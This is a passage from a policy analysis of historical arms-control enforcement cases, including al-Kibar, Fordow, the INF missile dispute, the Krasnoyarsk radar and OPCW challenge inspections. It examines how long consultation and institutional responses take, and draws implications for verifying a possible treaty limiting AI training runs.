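More evidence might not have settled this disagreement. How sure a government must be before it strikes depends on how much harm it thinks a mistaken strike would do compared with a missed violation, so two governments can agree on the probability of a violation and still disagree about whether to attack. Suppose both put the chance of a Syrian weapons programme at 80%. If Israel thought the two mistakes would be equally harmful, it would need to be more than 50% sure, so it would attack. If Washington, already fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, thought a mistaken strike would do nine times as much harm as a missed programme, it would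 need to be more than 90% sure, so it would hold back. More briefings might change the 80% estimate, but they would do little to change how each government weighed the two mistakes.

Consultation ended there because Israel could act alone. Bush did not try to stop it. An American intelligence official later told reporters that Israel had acted "without a green light from us", according to The Washington Times (2008). Israel also bypassed the IAEA and the Security Council (Brookings, *Iran*).

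Talking to Washington took 86 of the 182 days, but it probably did not delay the strike by that much. Israeli special forces were already collecting soil samples near the reactor in June, and Israel's ministers argued for several more weeks after Bush's call. Defence Minister Ehud Barak wanted more time to prepare for Syrian retaliation. Israel had little time left when it struck, because American officials judged that the reactor could have started up at any time after early August, though it probably needed weeks or months of testing first. The American review between 18 April and 17 June took about as long as a training run of 10^27 operations on 500,000 chips.

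Acting alone also weakened the public case against Syria. The United States kept its evidence from the public for more than seven months after the strike because officials feared that publicity would push Syria to retaliate. During that time, Syria blew up what remained of the building and buried the site. The IAEA's Board didn't find Syria in noncompliance until June 2011, 45 months after the strike destroyed the reactor.

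### Fordow: a secret kept for a small group

The United States, Britain and France shared intelligence on Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow to win over governments that could block sanctions. The plant was still under construction inside a mountain near the city of Qom. American officials later said they had first become suspicious in about 2006, and they briefed Barack Obama on the site before he took office in January 2009. He disclosed it with the French and British leaders on 25 September 2009, about three years after the first suspicions and eight months into his presidency.

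For much of that time, analysts could not be sure what the tunnels were for. Officials said they had waited until construction was so advanced that Iran could not easily deny it was building an enrichment plant. If they had spoken earlier, Iran could have claimed another use for the tunnels or moved the project, and it might have discovered how they knew. Those years were therefore mostly confirmation, and only the last months, when the three governments prepared their case and chose when to present it, count as consultation. Iran then forced the timing by telling the IAEA about the plant on 21 September, apparently because it had learned that the plant had been discovered.

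Obama told Russia's president that week, and American officials briefed China soon afterwards. Both could veto sanctions. On 9 June 2010, eight and a half months after the disclosure, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1929 with 12 votes in favour. Brazil and Turkey voted against it, and Lebanon abstained.

Fordow helped persuade the Council, but it is hard to say how much it helped, because the Council had been imposing sanctions on Iran since 2006, a proposed exchange of Iranian uranium for reactor fuel had failed, and Washington had bargained with Moscow and Beijing over other matters. The sanctions did not close the plant, and Iran began enriching uranium there around the start of 2012.

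The U.S. government had earlier held back its evidence on al-Kibar until it was useful. When it released the evidence in April 2008, an official said the timing should help in talks with North Korea and encourage other countries to enforce the UN resolutions on Iran. Such delays can win support, but only if the violator needs longer to finish than the accuser needs to prepare. Fordow, for example, was still more than two years from operation when the three leaders spoke.

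### NATO and the Russian missile

Most European governments said little after the January 2014 briefing, even once Washington had published its finding that July. ECFR's *Russia, Germany, and the INF* criticises the German government for not commenting on the issue. Kubiak (2018), in *The INF Treaty*, gives several reasons for the silence. The European allies were not parties to the treaty, and other Russian missiles could already reach them. They also disagreed about how to deal with Russia, and some did not find the American evidence compelling. She writes that Washington needed more than three years to persuade the allies.

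NATO's language hardened as Washington released more information. In November 2017 an American official publicly named the missile, and RFE/RL reports that Defense Secretary Jim Mattis briefed allied ministers that month. On 15 December the allies said in the *Statement by the North Atlantic Council* (2017) that a Russian missile system "raises serious concerns", but they still did not call it a violation. At their summit in July 2018 they complained of Russian denials and promised to preserve the treaty.

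Three months later Trump announced that the United States would leave, although Mattis had assured the allies a few weeks earlier that Washington would make the decision with them. Shephard Media's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty* describes Coats's trip to Brussels in late November as an effort to explain the decision, which Trump had already made.

The allies did eventually see more of the evidence. Eckel (2018), in *Standoff Over INF Treaty Enters New Phase*, cites a Der Spiegel report that American officials had shared raw intelligence, including satellite imagery of a flight and details of the companies that built the missile. The Dutch government told its parliament that it could independently confirm the violation, making the Netherlands the first ally to do so publicly. German intelligence services found the American evidence "convincing", according to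 Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2018), a blog by the arms control researcher Pavel Podvig.

In the *NATO Foreign Ministers' statement* of 4 December 2018, published by the UK government, all 29 allies declared that the missile violated the treaty and supported the American finding of material breach. In a press conference published by NATO, Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg credited consultation, briefings and shared intelligence for the common position.

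Trump's announcement probably mattered at least as much. The allies reached their joint finding 45 days after it, having failed to reach one in the previous four years and nine months. Germany and others pressed Secretary of State Mike Pompeo to give diplomacy one last chance, and he gave Russia 60 days. The Moscow Times presents the allies' declaration as what they gave in return. Better evidence and stronger American pressure arrived within weeks of each other, so nobody can say how quickly either would have worked alone. Showing the raw intelligence in 2014 might have persuaded the governments that doubted the charge, but not those that just wanted to avoid a quarrel with Moscow.

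The long consultation did little to delay the American response. The United States announced economic measures and research on a new missile in December 2017, a year before the joint finding, and needed no ally's permission for either. At most, consultation delayed the formal notice of withdrawal by 15 weeks, from Trump's announcement to 2 February 2019. In return, the United States got its allies' backing, which they repeated in NATO's *Statement on Russia's failure to comply with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (2019) the day before it gave notice.

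Agreeing on a joint military response was harder. In late 2018 the allies were reportedly weighing about three dozen military and diplomatic options. Kubiak thought cruise missile defences were the only military option that would directly protect Europe from the 9M729. No European government had offered to host new American missiles. If the United States had needed a European base for its first response, talks with allies could easily have become the longest part of the delay.

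### Britain, France and German disarmament

Two close allies can also disagree for years. The Versailles Treaty of 1919 cut the German army to 100,000 men, banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft, and allowed Allied inspectors to go anywhere in Germany. The US Senate rejected the treaty, which left Britain and France to enforce it. According to Koch and colleagues, France, which had suffered most of the fighting on its own soil, wanted every clause enforced. Britain hoped to end the inspections within months because it worried more about the Soviet Union, German communists and an over-powerful France.

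When the two acted together, Germany gave way quickly. At a conference in Spa in the summer of 1920, they threatened to occupy German territory, and Germany soon met most of their demands. A new German government accepted another ultimatum the following year.

The two allies did not keep this up. Throughout 1924 they hinted that they would withdraw troops from the northern Rhineland in January 1925 if German disarmament was satisfactory. In December the inspectors reported that Germany was rebuilding its general staff, training volunteers and keeping too many weapons, so the troops stayed. Germany then proposed a security treaty, which the three countries and others concluded at Locarno in October 1925. British and French troops left the northern Rhineland at the end of January 1926 with the violations unresolved. The inspections ended a year later, and the League of Nations took over the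 job but did nothing.

By March 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland, Britain and France disagreed less than before, but they had converged on letting the matter drop. France would use force only if Britain joined in, and Britain suggested leaving the response to the League. Koch and colleagues report a consensus among historians that force would have succeeded quickly. French leaders did not know this because they greatly overestimated the German army.

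### Is bilateral enforcement faster?

Koch and colleagues conclude that compliance is "generally easier to enforce" for bilateral agreements than for multilateral ones. The only violation in their study that ended peacefully was the Krasnoyarsk radar, which broke a bilateral treaty. America's allies doubted that the radar was a serious violation, and Koch and colleagues think the allies would not have kept insisting for more than six years that it be removed if they had been parties to the treaty.

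That argument is plausible for persistence, but it is weak evidence about speed. Only one of the four cases succeeded and only one was purely bilateral, so by chance these would be the same case a quarter of the time. Gorbachev's rise to power also helped, and it was unrelated to how many states had signed the treaty. Besides choosing cases in which a violation had occurred, Koch and colleagues chose disputes that lasted for years, so that they could follow how each side's behaviour changed. A multilateral dispute that ended in three months would therefore have been excluded.

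Other cases do not show that bilateral treaties bring faster responses:

| Case | Type of treaty | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Bilateral | About 6 years from US complaint to Soviet agreement to dismantle | Radar dismantled |
| 9M729 missile | Bilateral | 71 months from first indications to measures aimed at the missile | Russia kept the missile and the treaty ended |
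| Al-Kibar | Multilateral | 6 months from Israel's photographs to the strike | Reactor destroyed |
| Fordow | Multilateral | 8½ months from disclosure to new UN sanctions | Plant opened |
| German disarmament | Multilateral | 25 months from the inspectors' report to the end of inspections | Violations continued |

The delays in the table start and end at different events, so the cases cannot be ranked precisely. But the fastest response came under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has nearly 200 members, because one state was willing to bomb the reactor without the others' help. Of the two bilateral cases, the 9M729 dispute took longer to end, and the accuser spent years looking for a response.

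Consultation time probably depends more on how many governments must help with the response than on how many signed the treaty. Israel needed no other government's help to destroy al-Kibar. New UN sanctions on Iran needed nine votes and no veto, and new missiles in Europe would have needed a country willing to host them. A state that can act alone may skip its allies or consult them while it prepares. It may still have to wait for the violator to act, as the United States did when it wanted the Soviet Union to tear down its radar at Krasnoyarsk.

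## What happens when the accused state is confronted?

The Soviet Union argued over its radar near Krasnoyarsk for more than six years before agreeing to tear it down. An American satellite found the building site in July 1983, and Mikhail Gorbachev conceded in September 1989. Internal papers from both governments are now public, so historians can compare what Soviet officials told the Americans with what they told each other.

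### Why the location of a radar mattered

A national missile defence needs interceptors, launchers and large radars that track incoming warheads. A state can build the interceptors and launchers in secret, store them and deploy them fairly quickly, but the radars take much longer. Koch and colleagues cite an estimate of five to seven years for a Soviet large phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically from a fixed face the size of a building. The ABM Treaty therefore restricted where early-warning radars could stand, so that neither side could prepare a national defence without giving the other years of notice.

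The Krasnoyarsk radar stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory. Its receiver building was about 80 metres high and 150 metres long. Former Soviet officials say they first considered a legal site at Norilsk, in the Arctic, but building on permafrost would have been difficult and expensive. They knew Krasnoyarsk would break the treaty and expected Washington to treat it as a technical violation.

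Pentagon officials rejected this account and thought the site was best suited to a radar for directing interceptors. The CIA concluded in 1986 that the radar was mainly for detecting and tracking missiles, and that it closed the last gap in Soviet early warning. The agency also thought the Soviets had picked the site to save money and be near transport (Hoffman, 2010, *The Glasnost tours*). That makes the Soviet explanation fairly believable, but the location broke the treaty whatever the motive.

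### Seventy-four months

| Date | Event | Months since detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Soviet leaders reportedly decide to build the radar | |
| 1981 or 1982 | Construction begins | |
| July 1983 | An American satellite detects the site | 0 |
| Later in 1983 | The United States raises it in the treaty's Standing Consultative Commission | Up to 5 |
| January 1984 | The United States calls it "almost certainly" a violation | 6 |
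| February 1985 | The United States calls it a violation without the qualifier | 19 |
| October 1985 | Soviet negotiators offer to stop work if the United States stops work on two of its own radars | 27 |
| May 1986 | President Reagan announces responses to Soviet violations in general | 34 |
| September 1987 | Members of Congress visit the radar | 50 |
| October 1987 | Gorbachev announces a one-year halt in construction | 51 |
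| July 1988 | Moscow offers to dismantle the radar in return for a pledge on the ABM Treaty | 60 |
| August 1988 | A formal review of the treaty ends without agreement | 61 |
| September 1989 | Gorbachev agrees to dismantle the radar without conditions | 74 |
| October 1989 | Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze publicly admits the violation | 75 |
| May 1990 | American officials see the first evidence of dismantling | 82 |

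Washington took about 6 months to reach a hedged finding and another 13 to reach a firm one. It then waited 55 months, three quarters of the whole period, for the Soviet Union to agree to the remedy.

The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* attributes the satellite's late discovery of the site to cloud and the long Arctic night. Koch and colleagues add that American intelligence had no particular reason to search that part of Siberia. The Soviets had not tried to hide the building and expected the Americans to find it soon after work began.

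### What a consultative commission can do

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission, their first closed body for compliance questions. Delegations normally met in Geneva twice a year, and each side volunteered whatever information it thought would reassure the other.

This arrangement works well when the accused government wants to clear up a misunderstanding. In 1978, for example, the commission agreed on rules for using air-defence radars at missile test ranges. A year later, the Carter administration told the Senate that the Soviets had stopped or satisfactorily explained every activity it had raised in the commission. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary under Reagan, thought Carter's officials had accepted the violations. He called the commission a technical forum for ambiguities and said the real problem was violations.

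*Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) used a leaked secret report to describe the first exchange about Krasnoyarsk. General Richard Ellis, the American commissioner, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar broke the treaty. He asked the Soviets to stop building until the two sides had settled the matter. Starodubov called the charge "groundless" and refused. A pause would have delayed the project and cost Moscow some money if the radar was legal, but it would have kept the violation from getting worse during the talks.

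Koch and colleagues consider the commission's later meetings on the radar largely a formality. Soviet delegates had no authority to change their official position, and the Americans did not want to change theirs. Podvig and Woolf think more highly of the commission because it helped the two sides reach a common understanding of the facts. Soviet delegates eventually conceded there that the radar would be poor at tracking objects in space. Both assessments seem right, since the meetings helped establish what the radar was but did not decide what would happen to it.

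*National Security Decision Directive 313*, published in the State Department's historical series Foreign Relations of the United States, instructed the American delegation to the August 1988 treaty review to put its complaints on record, avoid technical discussions and refrain from negotiating. But William Burns, who headed the delegation, also had lunch alone with Viktor Karpov of the Soviet foreign ministry, and their conversation there was more revealing than the formal review.

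The *Editorial Note* on the review in *Foreign Relations of the United States* reproduces reports of these meetings. On 24 August, Karpov conceded that the radar was in the wrong place and said Moscow might have to destroy it. On 27 August, he asked the Americans not to "rub its nose in it" if the Soviet Union gave way. On 30 August, he said he had no instructions to agree to destruction and that a Kremlin faction strongly opposed it. On 1 September, the USSR delegation (1988) publicly repeated that the radar was for tracking objects in space and complained that Washington wanted to dismantle a station that "does not yet exist".

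Karpov could admit things in private that his government still denied in public, which gave the Americans a reason to keep pressing. But he could not remedy the violation himself, and the remedy did not come for another year.

### How the Soviet Union played for time

The space-tracking story relied on a gap in the treaty. During the original negotiations, the United States had first asked for the right to approve large radars built for other purposes, and then for advance notice of them. The Soviets refused both, and the treaty put no limits on radars for tracking satellites. Starodubov could therefore claim that the Krasnoyarsk radar would follow manned spacecraft and help check that both sides kept their obligations in space.

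American officials replied that the radar faced the horizon, where missiles would first appear, and could not watch Soviet spacecraft entering orbit or landing. The Soviet Union also had other radars better suited to that task. Even so, the Federation of American Scientists wrote in March 1984 that the dispute was ultimately about interpreting intent. American negotiators later blamed both sides for failing to agree in 1972 on how to recognise a space-tracking radar. In the September 1988 *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (Foreign Relations of the United States), they warned that the problem would recur unless the two governments agreed on criteria.

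Soviet officials did not believe the space-tracking claim either. Katayev (1986), an arms specialist on the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, wrote in an internal note on 24 December 1986 that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty. The Soviet delegation repeated the claim in Geneva 20 months later. Gorbachev and Shevardnadze seem to have avoided it in private talks with Reagan and Secretary of State George Shultz, and offered bargains instead.

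Soviet delegates also argued in 1983 that nobody could judge the radar before it began operating. Gertz reported that American officials expected it to be operating by 1988, so accepting the argument would have meant waiting about five years and losing the advance notice the treaty was supposed to provide. The members of Congress who visited in 1987 accepted a version of this argument. They thought that the radar was for early warning, but that construction was at too early a stage to count as a violation. The treaty left them more room to argue this because it banned each side from "deploying" such radars in the wrong place, rather than from starting to build them.

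Moscow countered that the treaty forbade new American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain because they were outside American territory. Washington answered that it was modernising radars that predated the treaty and that the treaty allowed this. Podvig and Woolf think the Soviet complaint had some technical merit.

Soviet leaders hoped to drop their counter-charge in exchange for the United States dropping its accusation against them. In the National Security Archive's *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, dated 21 November 1987, six senior officials, including Shevardnadze and the head of the KGB, discussed such a deal, which would also have mothballed all three disputed radars. Even a weak counter-charge takes time to answer. When the Soviets complained about a radar at Vardø in Norway during the 1988 review, White House staff first had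 to find out what it was.

The Soviets also offered a series of partial remedies:

| Offer | What Moscow wanted or proposed | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| Stop construction (1985) | A halt to work at Thule and Fylingdales | A partly built radar |
| Remove the equipment (1988) | A US promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for about ten years | The buildings |
| Fit baffles to restrict the beam (August 1988) | Inspections to confirm the change | A radar limited to tracking objects in space |
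| Run the site jointly (August 1988) | A shared station for tracking objects in deep space | A working radar |
| Create an international space research centre (September 1988) | Destruction of the transmitter's antenna only | The receiver and both buildings |

The ten-year promise was the most ambitious demand. It would have restricted Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop a national missile defence, so Moscow was offering to return to compliance in exchange for a concession it badly wanted. The November 1987 memorandum had called this exchange a "measure of last resort". Karpov described a version of it to reporters eight months later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. Washington refused, and 14 months later it got the whole radar dismantled without making the promise.

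The Americans had asked for a halt to construction in 1983, but by the time Gorbachev offered one, Shultz would accept nothing short of dismantling. The Americans lost little by holding out because they could see that construction had slowed. Shultz was right to refuse a halt as the final settlement, but a halt in 1983 would have been worth having while the two sides talked.

### How much evidence to show

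Iklé warned that politicians would doubt they could persuade the public of a violation unless the violator admitted it. Senator Malcolm Wallop repeated the point in an article that Reagan's national security adviser sent to the president in October 1983, now in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983). An accuser therefore feels pressure to publish more evidence, even if this might expose its sources.

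In the Krasnoyarsk case, Washington largely avoided having to choose between proving its charge and protecting its intelligence sources. The radar's location and orientation were enough to prove the violation, and Moscow already knew that American satellites could photograph a structure 80 metres high. The discovery was public within weeks. In August 1983 the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* described the satellite photographs and criticised the Reagan administration for its silence. In the later dispute over the 9M729 missile, by contrast, Russia could keep denying the charge because the crucial evidence stayed secret.

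Ellis also used evidence that exposed no source. He pointed out that the radar closely resembled others that the Soviets had identified as early-warning radars. An accused state's earlier declarations can be very useful because the state cannot easily dismiss them as foreign fabrications.

The Soviet government knew what it was building without seeing American photographs, but a specific public charge could still help officials in Moscow who wanted a different policy. Katayev wrote his note because Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, had accused the Soviets of several violations in a speech the month before. Katayev was checking Gates's claims for his superiors.

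Yevgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who favoured openness, then won permission to take three members of Congress, an American scientist and some journalists to the radar in September 1987. They took more than 1,000 photographs. The members of Congress concluded that the radar was suited neither to tracking spacecraft, which Moscow said was its purpose, nor to directing interceptors, which Pentagon officials feared it was for. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the State Department welcomed the visit but called such tours "no substitute for effective verification". Podvig and Woolf think the visit helped move the dispute forward, while Koch and colleagues doubt that such visits could resolve much. The visit weakened the Soviet cover story, but agreement took another two years.

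An accuser also has to decide when to speak, since an early charge may lead the violator to move the project, as it might have done at Fordow, or hurry to finish it. The Americans could raise the Krasnoyarsk radar quickly because the Soviets could neither move it nor finish it soon. Waiting three months to gather better evidence or protect a source takes up 5% of a five-year project, but a violation that consists of a 58-day training run would be over before the wait ended.

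### Why Moscow gave way

Koch and colleagues give most of the credit to the United States for demanding full dismantling year after year. Ford (2020), then a senior State Department official, gives a similar account in *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, quoting a 1990 government report that credited Washington's "uncompromising demand" for compliance. But constant pressure cannot explain the timing, because the United States was already demanding full dismantling years before Gorbachev agreed.

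Gorbachev's rise to power is also only a partial explanation. He became Soviet leader in March 1985 but kept the radar for another four and a half years. He did want to cut military spending, gain more control over the armed forces and improve relations with the West. By 1989 the two countries had also made progress towards the START treaty, but the United States had said in its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) that it could not conclude the treaty while the radar existed.

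The best explanation combines these. Gorbachev agreed to give up the radar because he wanted START and better relations, and he agreed to demolish it completely because Washington had refused every settlement short of that. He had some reason to doubt that Washington would withhold new treaties over the radar. In March 1987 Reagan had called compliance with existing treaties an essential condition for new ones, but he signed the INF Treaty nine months later with the radar still standing. Washington held to the condition for START until the Soviets gave in. In early 1990 President George H. W. Bush privately decided that he could sign START before the demolition was complete if the Soviets were making reasonable progress.

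The United States never devised a penalty specifically for the radar. Reagan asked the Pentagon for possible responses to Soviet violations in June 1985. In May 1986 he announced that the United States would continue existing missile programmes, speed up work on a cruise missile and stop observing SALT II, an earlier arms treaty that the Senate had never ratified. If these general measures count as the first response, the response lag was 34 months. Koch and colleagues found no sign that officials considered economic sanctions.

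In August 1988, more than five years after detection, Reagan told the Pentagon to develop "appropriate and proportionate responses", according to a White House statement from the Reagan Library (1988). The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that the study would not be ready until 1 November. Officials in the defence secretary's office also wanted to declare a material breach, which could have led to the end of the ABM Treaty. The State Department objected, and the United States never made the declaration.

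American leaders had reasons to be patient. Kenneth Adelman, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said in 1985 that Soviet violations had not yet harmed US security. Podvig and Woolf add that the dispute gave the administration an argument against critics of the Strategic Defense Initiative, which was itself incompatible with the ABM Treaty. The case is therefore weak evidence that talks alone can stop a violator who is about to gain something valuable.

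Shevardnadze also needed a way to explain the retreat to people at home. In October 1989 he told the Soviet legislature that it had taken the leadership some time to learn the whole truth about the station. Hoffman calls this dubious, since Shevardnadze had signed the November 1987 memorandum. The excuse let Soviet leaders blame the military for the violation and did the Americans no harm.

### Why six years was not too long

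The United States could wait because demolition would undo most of what the Soviets had gained. In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, Nitze and Timbie, two American arms control advisers, told Shultz in September 1988 that a settlement had to remove the early-warning capability and restore the construction time that the treaty's negotiators had counted on. They therefore wanted the Soviets to destroy both antennas and the buildings that held them. If intact buildings had saved three years of a five-year project, the Soviets could have rebuilt the radar in two years.

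Dismantling the radar was also slow. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported the first evidence of work eight months after Gorbachev promised to dismantle it. By February 1993, the receiver building was down from 19 storeys to five. The United States had agreed in principle to let Russia turn what was left into a furniture factory, but American officials saw no sign that it ever did. Satellite photographs from 2017 show that the radar is gone.

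The Soviet Union did not get a working radar at Krasnoyarsk during this delay. But a state training an AI model in violation of a treaty could finish a 58-day run between two meetings of a commission that met twice a year. Washington took six months to call the radar "almost certainly" a violation, which would be long enough for three such runs. Demolishing the data centre afterwards would not recover copies of the model.

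## How long do international institutions take to act, and do deadlines help?

The UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006, 52 months after an exile group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Negotiators have tried to prevent such delays by writing deadlines into treaties, some as short as 12 hours. Two procedures with such deadlines ran in 2025 and 2026, and both finished on time. But the deadlines apply only once a government starts the procedure, and in one case that took more than six years.

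### Where the time goes

A complaint may first have to wait for a meeting. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, has an Executive Council of 41 states. The Council held its last regular session of 2025 in October (OPCW, 2025), and the next opened on 10 March 2026. A complaint that just missed the October session would have waited five months, long enough for two 58-day training runs. The Council can hold special sessions, as can the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors, which normally meets five times a year. But a member has to request one, and diplomats then need instructions from their capitals.

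The accused state usually gets a chance to explain itself. Its answer raises new questions, and unless the treaty sets a time limit, each round of questions and answers can last as long as the state likes.

Inspectors also need time to collect samples, analyse them and write a report that will stand up to challenge. They may first have to wait for a request. The OPCW's staff, for example, can open an investigation of alleged chemical weapons use only if member states ask for one.

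The OPCW took 49 months to suspend some of Syria's rights after Syria used sarin at Ltamenah in March 2017. According to al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021), an OPCW report blamed the Syrian government in April 2020. The organisation's members then gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities involved. Syria missed the deadline, and the members suspended the rights in April 2021. Syria remained a member, but SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, reports that it lost its vote, its right to stand for the Council and its right to hold office in the organisation.

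A Security Council veto lengthened the delay in assigning blame for chemical attacks in Syria. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW could name the perpetrators until Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in late 2017, and OPCW members did not vote to let their own organisation assign blame until June 2018. The backlog remained after the Syrian government fell. In *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (March 2026), Britain's representative, Rampling, welcomed a new report on an attack in 2016.

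Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and a resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. The threat of a veto delays action even when nobody casts one, because sponsors weaken their drafts or hold them back. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but New Paradigms Forum's *Learning from the NPT Regime's Challenges* dates serious international sanctions to 2017, too late to make much difference. It adds that the difficulty of acting together also made governments reluctant to admit that violations existed. The Carter administration had been similarly reluctant over the Vela flash.

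### Iran, 2002 to 2006

| Date | Event | Months since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | An exile group reveals the plant at Natanz | 0 |
| June 2003 | The IAEA reports that Iran failed to declare nuclear material and activities | 10 |
| September 2003 | The Board tells Iran to answer its questions by 31 October | 13 |
| October 2003 | Iran agrees with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment | 14 |
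| August 2005 | Iran resumes converting uranium | 36 |
| September 2005 | The Board finds Iran in noncompliance | 37 |
| February 2006 | The Board votes to report Iran to the Security Council | 42 |
| July 2006 | The Security Council demands that Iran stop enrichment by 31 August | 47 |
| December 2006 | The Security Council imposes sanctions | 52 |

The IAEA's statute requires the Board to report noncompliance to the Security Council but sets no deadline. The Board knew about Iran's undeclared nuclear material in June 2003 but did not find Iran in noncompliance until 27 months later. Britain, France and Germany held back the finding while they negotiated, and in return Iran suspended much of its enrichment work. Technical doubt explains little of the delay. When Iran restarted uranium conversion, the Board made the finding within about seven weeks, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions.

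So the delay had some benefit, at least until August 2005. The ten months between the Board's referral to the Security Council and the first sanctions are harder to defend, because Iran announced in April 2006 that it had enriched uranium to the level used in power reactors, while the Council's members were still arguing about what to demand.

The two deadlines in this history had very different results. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and accept closer inspections ten days before the October 2003 deadline. It ignored the deadline of 31 August 2006, and the Security Council then took 114 days to agree on a penalty. Iran had more to fear in 2003, a few months after the invasion of Iraq. The Council had also set the 2006 deadline without first agreeing on what would happen if Iran missed it.

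### Small breaches and powerful violators

A 2022 study in the *Nonproliferation Review* examined why some violations bring penalties and others only talks. It compared past incidents under the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and checked whether each response was the one the treaty prescribed. The incidents include Cuba's accusation that the United States had spread crop pests, the Soviet biological weapons programme, the late destruction of chemical stockpiles, Syria's chemical attacks, secret experiments in South Korea and Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991.

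The response depended partly on the scale of the violation. Large violations led to the measures prescribed by the treaty, but all the small ones led to consultation and cooperation, even where the treaty prescribed something else. For example, South Korean scientists secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000. When the IAEA reported this in 2004, its Board expressed concern but did not find South Korea in noncompliance or refer the matter to the Security Council. The Board had treated Iraq's much larger programme as noncompliance in July 1991 and referred it to the Council.

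The violator's identity mattered in every case. The study found that permanent members of the Security Council and their allies are effectively immune from punishment. Russia's vetoes on behalf of Syria are the clearest example.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allowed no extension for destroying chemical stockpiles beyond 29 April 2012, and the United States, Russia and Libya all missed that deadline. The other members had already agreed in late 2011 to let them continue under closer reporting. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

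With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether the response depended on the size of the violation or on which country committed it. South Korea's breach was tiny, but South Korea is also an American ally. Iraq's was large, but Iraq had also just lost a war, and no member of the Security Council was willing to protect it. Permanent members of the Council are not completely immune in bodies where they have no veto. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in a vote in November 2023, which was embarrassing but would be unlikely to stop a weapons programme.

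Both findings are discouraging for an agreement on AI training. Its most important parties would be the United States and China, which are both permanent members of the UN Security Council. And the first evidence of a covert training run might be an unusual power bill at one building, which other governments could easily treat as a minor matter for consultation.

### Manage the violator or punish it?

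An older argument about why states break treaties underlies the study. In 1993, the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states mostly mean to keep the agreements they sign. They attributed breaches to vague wording, lack of money or skill, and the time it takes to change what a government does. In their view, institutions should respond by asking questions, publishing information and offering help, because penalties are expensive to organise and seldom address the cause. Russia's late destruction of its chemical weapons supports this view, since sanctions would have left it with less money to destroy them.

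George Downs, a political scientist, and his co-authors replied that compliance looks good mainly because most treaties require little that states would not have done anyway. When a treaty requires a real sacrifice, states can gain by cheating, and only a penalty larger than the gain will deter them. Iklé's question rests on the same logic. Downs and his colleagues also described a third approach, which starts with a lenient treaty in the expectation that members will accept stricter rules as their interests change. The 2022 study added a "punitivist" model, based on penalties, to the managerial and transformational models.

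The record of what institutions did cannot show which approach works better. A small breach may lead to consultation because consultation suits it, or because no state wants to take on the burden of a stronger response. In practice, the two sides differ in how they regard time. Months of talks help a state that broke the rules through confusion or poverty to comply, but they give a deliberate violator the delay it wants, as they did for the Soviet Union over Krasnoyarsk.

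An accuser often cannot tell at first whether a government violated a treaty deliberately or out of confusion. A short deadline for an explanation or a visit helps, because a confused government can usually open a site within days, while a cheat has reasons to stall. A missed deadline is evidence of cheating but not proof, since a government with no banned weapons may also stall, as Iraq did. Setting a deadline still lets institutions begin with consultation without committing themselves to years of it.

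### What the treaty clocks require

The fastest full inspection procedure in force is the challenge inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article, any member can request one anywhere in another member's territory. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all Executive Council members (31 of 41) vote to stop it within 12 hours of the Council receiving the request.

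The later steps come from the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of the treaty's annex on verification.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Inspectors reach the edge of the site | 36 hours after arriving in the country |
| Talks on where the site's boundary lies end | 72 hours after inspectors reach the location |
| Inspectors get inside | 108 hours after arriving in the country |
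| Inspection ends | 84 hours, unless the inspected state agrees to more |
| Preliminary report | 72 hours after inspectors return to base |
| Draft final report | 20 days after the inspection |
| Final report | 30 days after the inspection |

An inspection takes 204 hours, or eight and a half days, if the state gets the minimum 12 hours of notice, uses all of the 108 hours allowed before inspectors get inside, and the inspection lasts the full 84 hours. The final report could arrive about 39 days after the notice. The inspectors' journey might add to this, because the treaty requires them to arrive as soon as possible but sets no time limit. The limits are tighter at declared chemical plants, where the briefing before entry may last no more than three hours.

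A violator could remove or hide a good deal of evidence in 108 hours. The inspected state has to start recording vehicles that leave the site within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country. Inspectors can later check outgoing trucks, but they may not search people or private cars. The state may also cover equipment and log off computers to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. These rules are reasonable for a factory that might hold tons of nerve agent, but under them somebody could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a drive.

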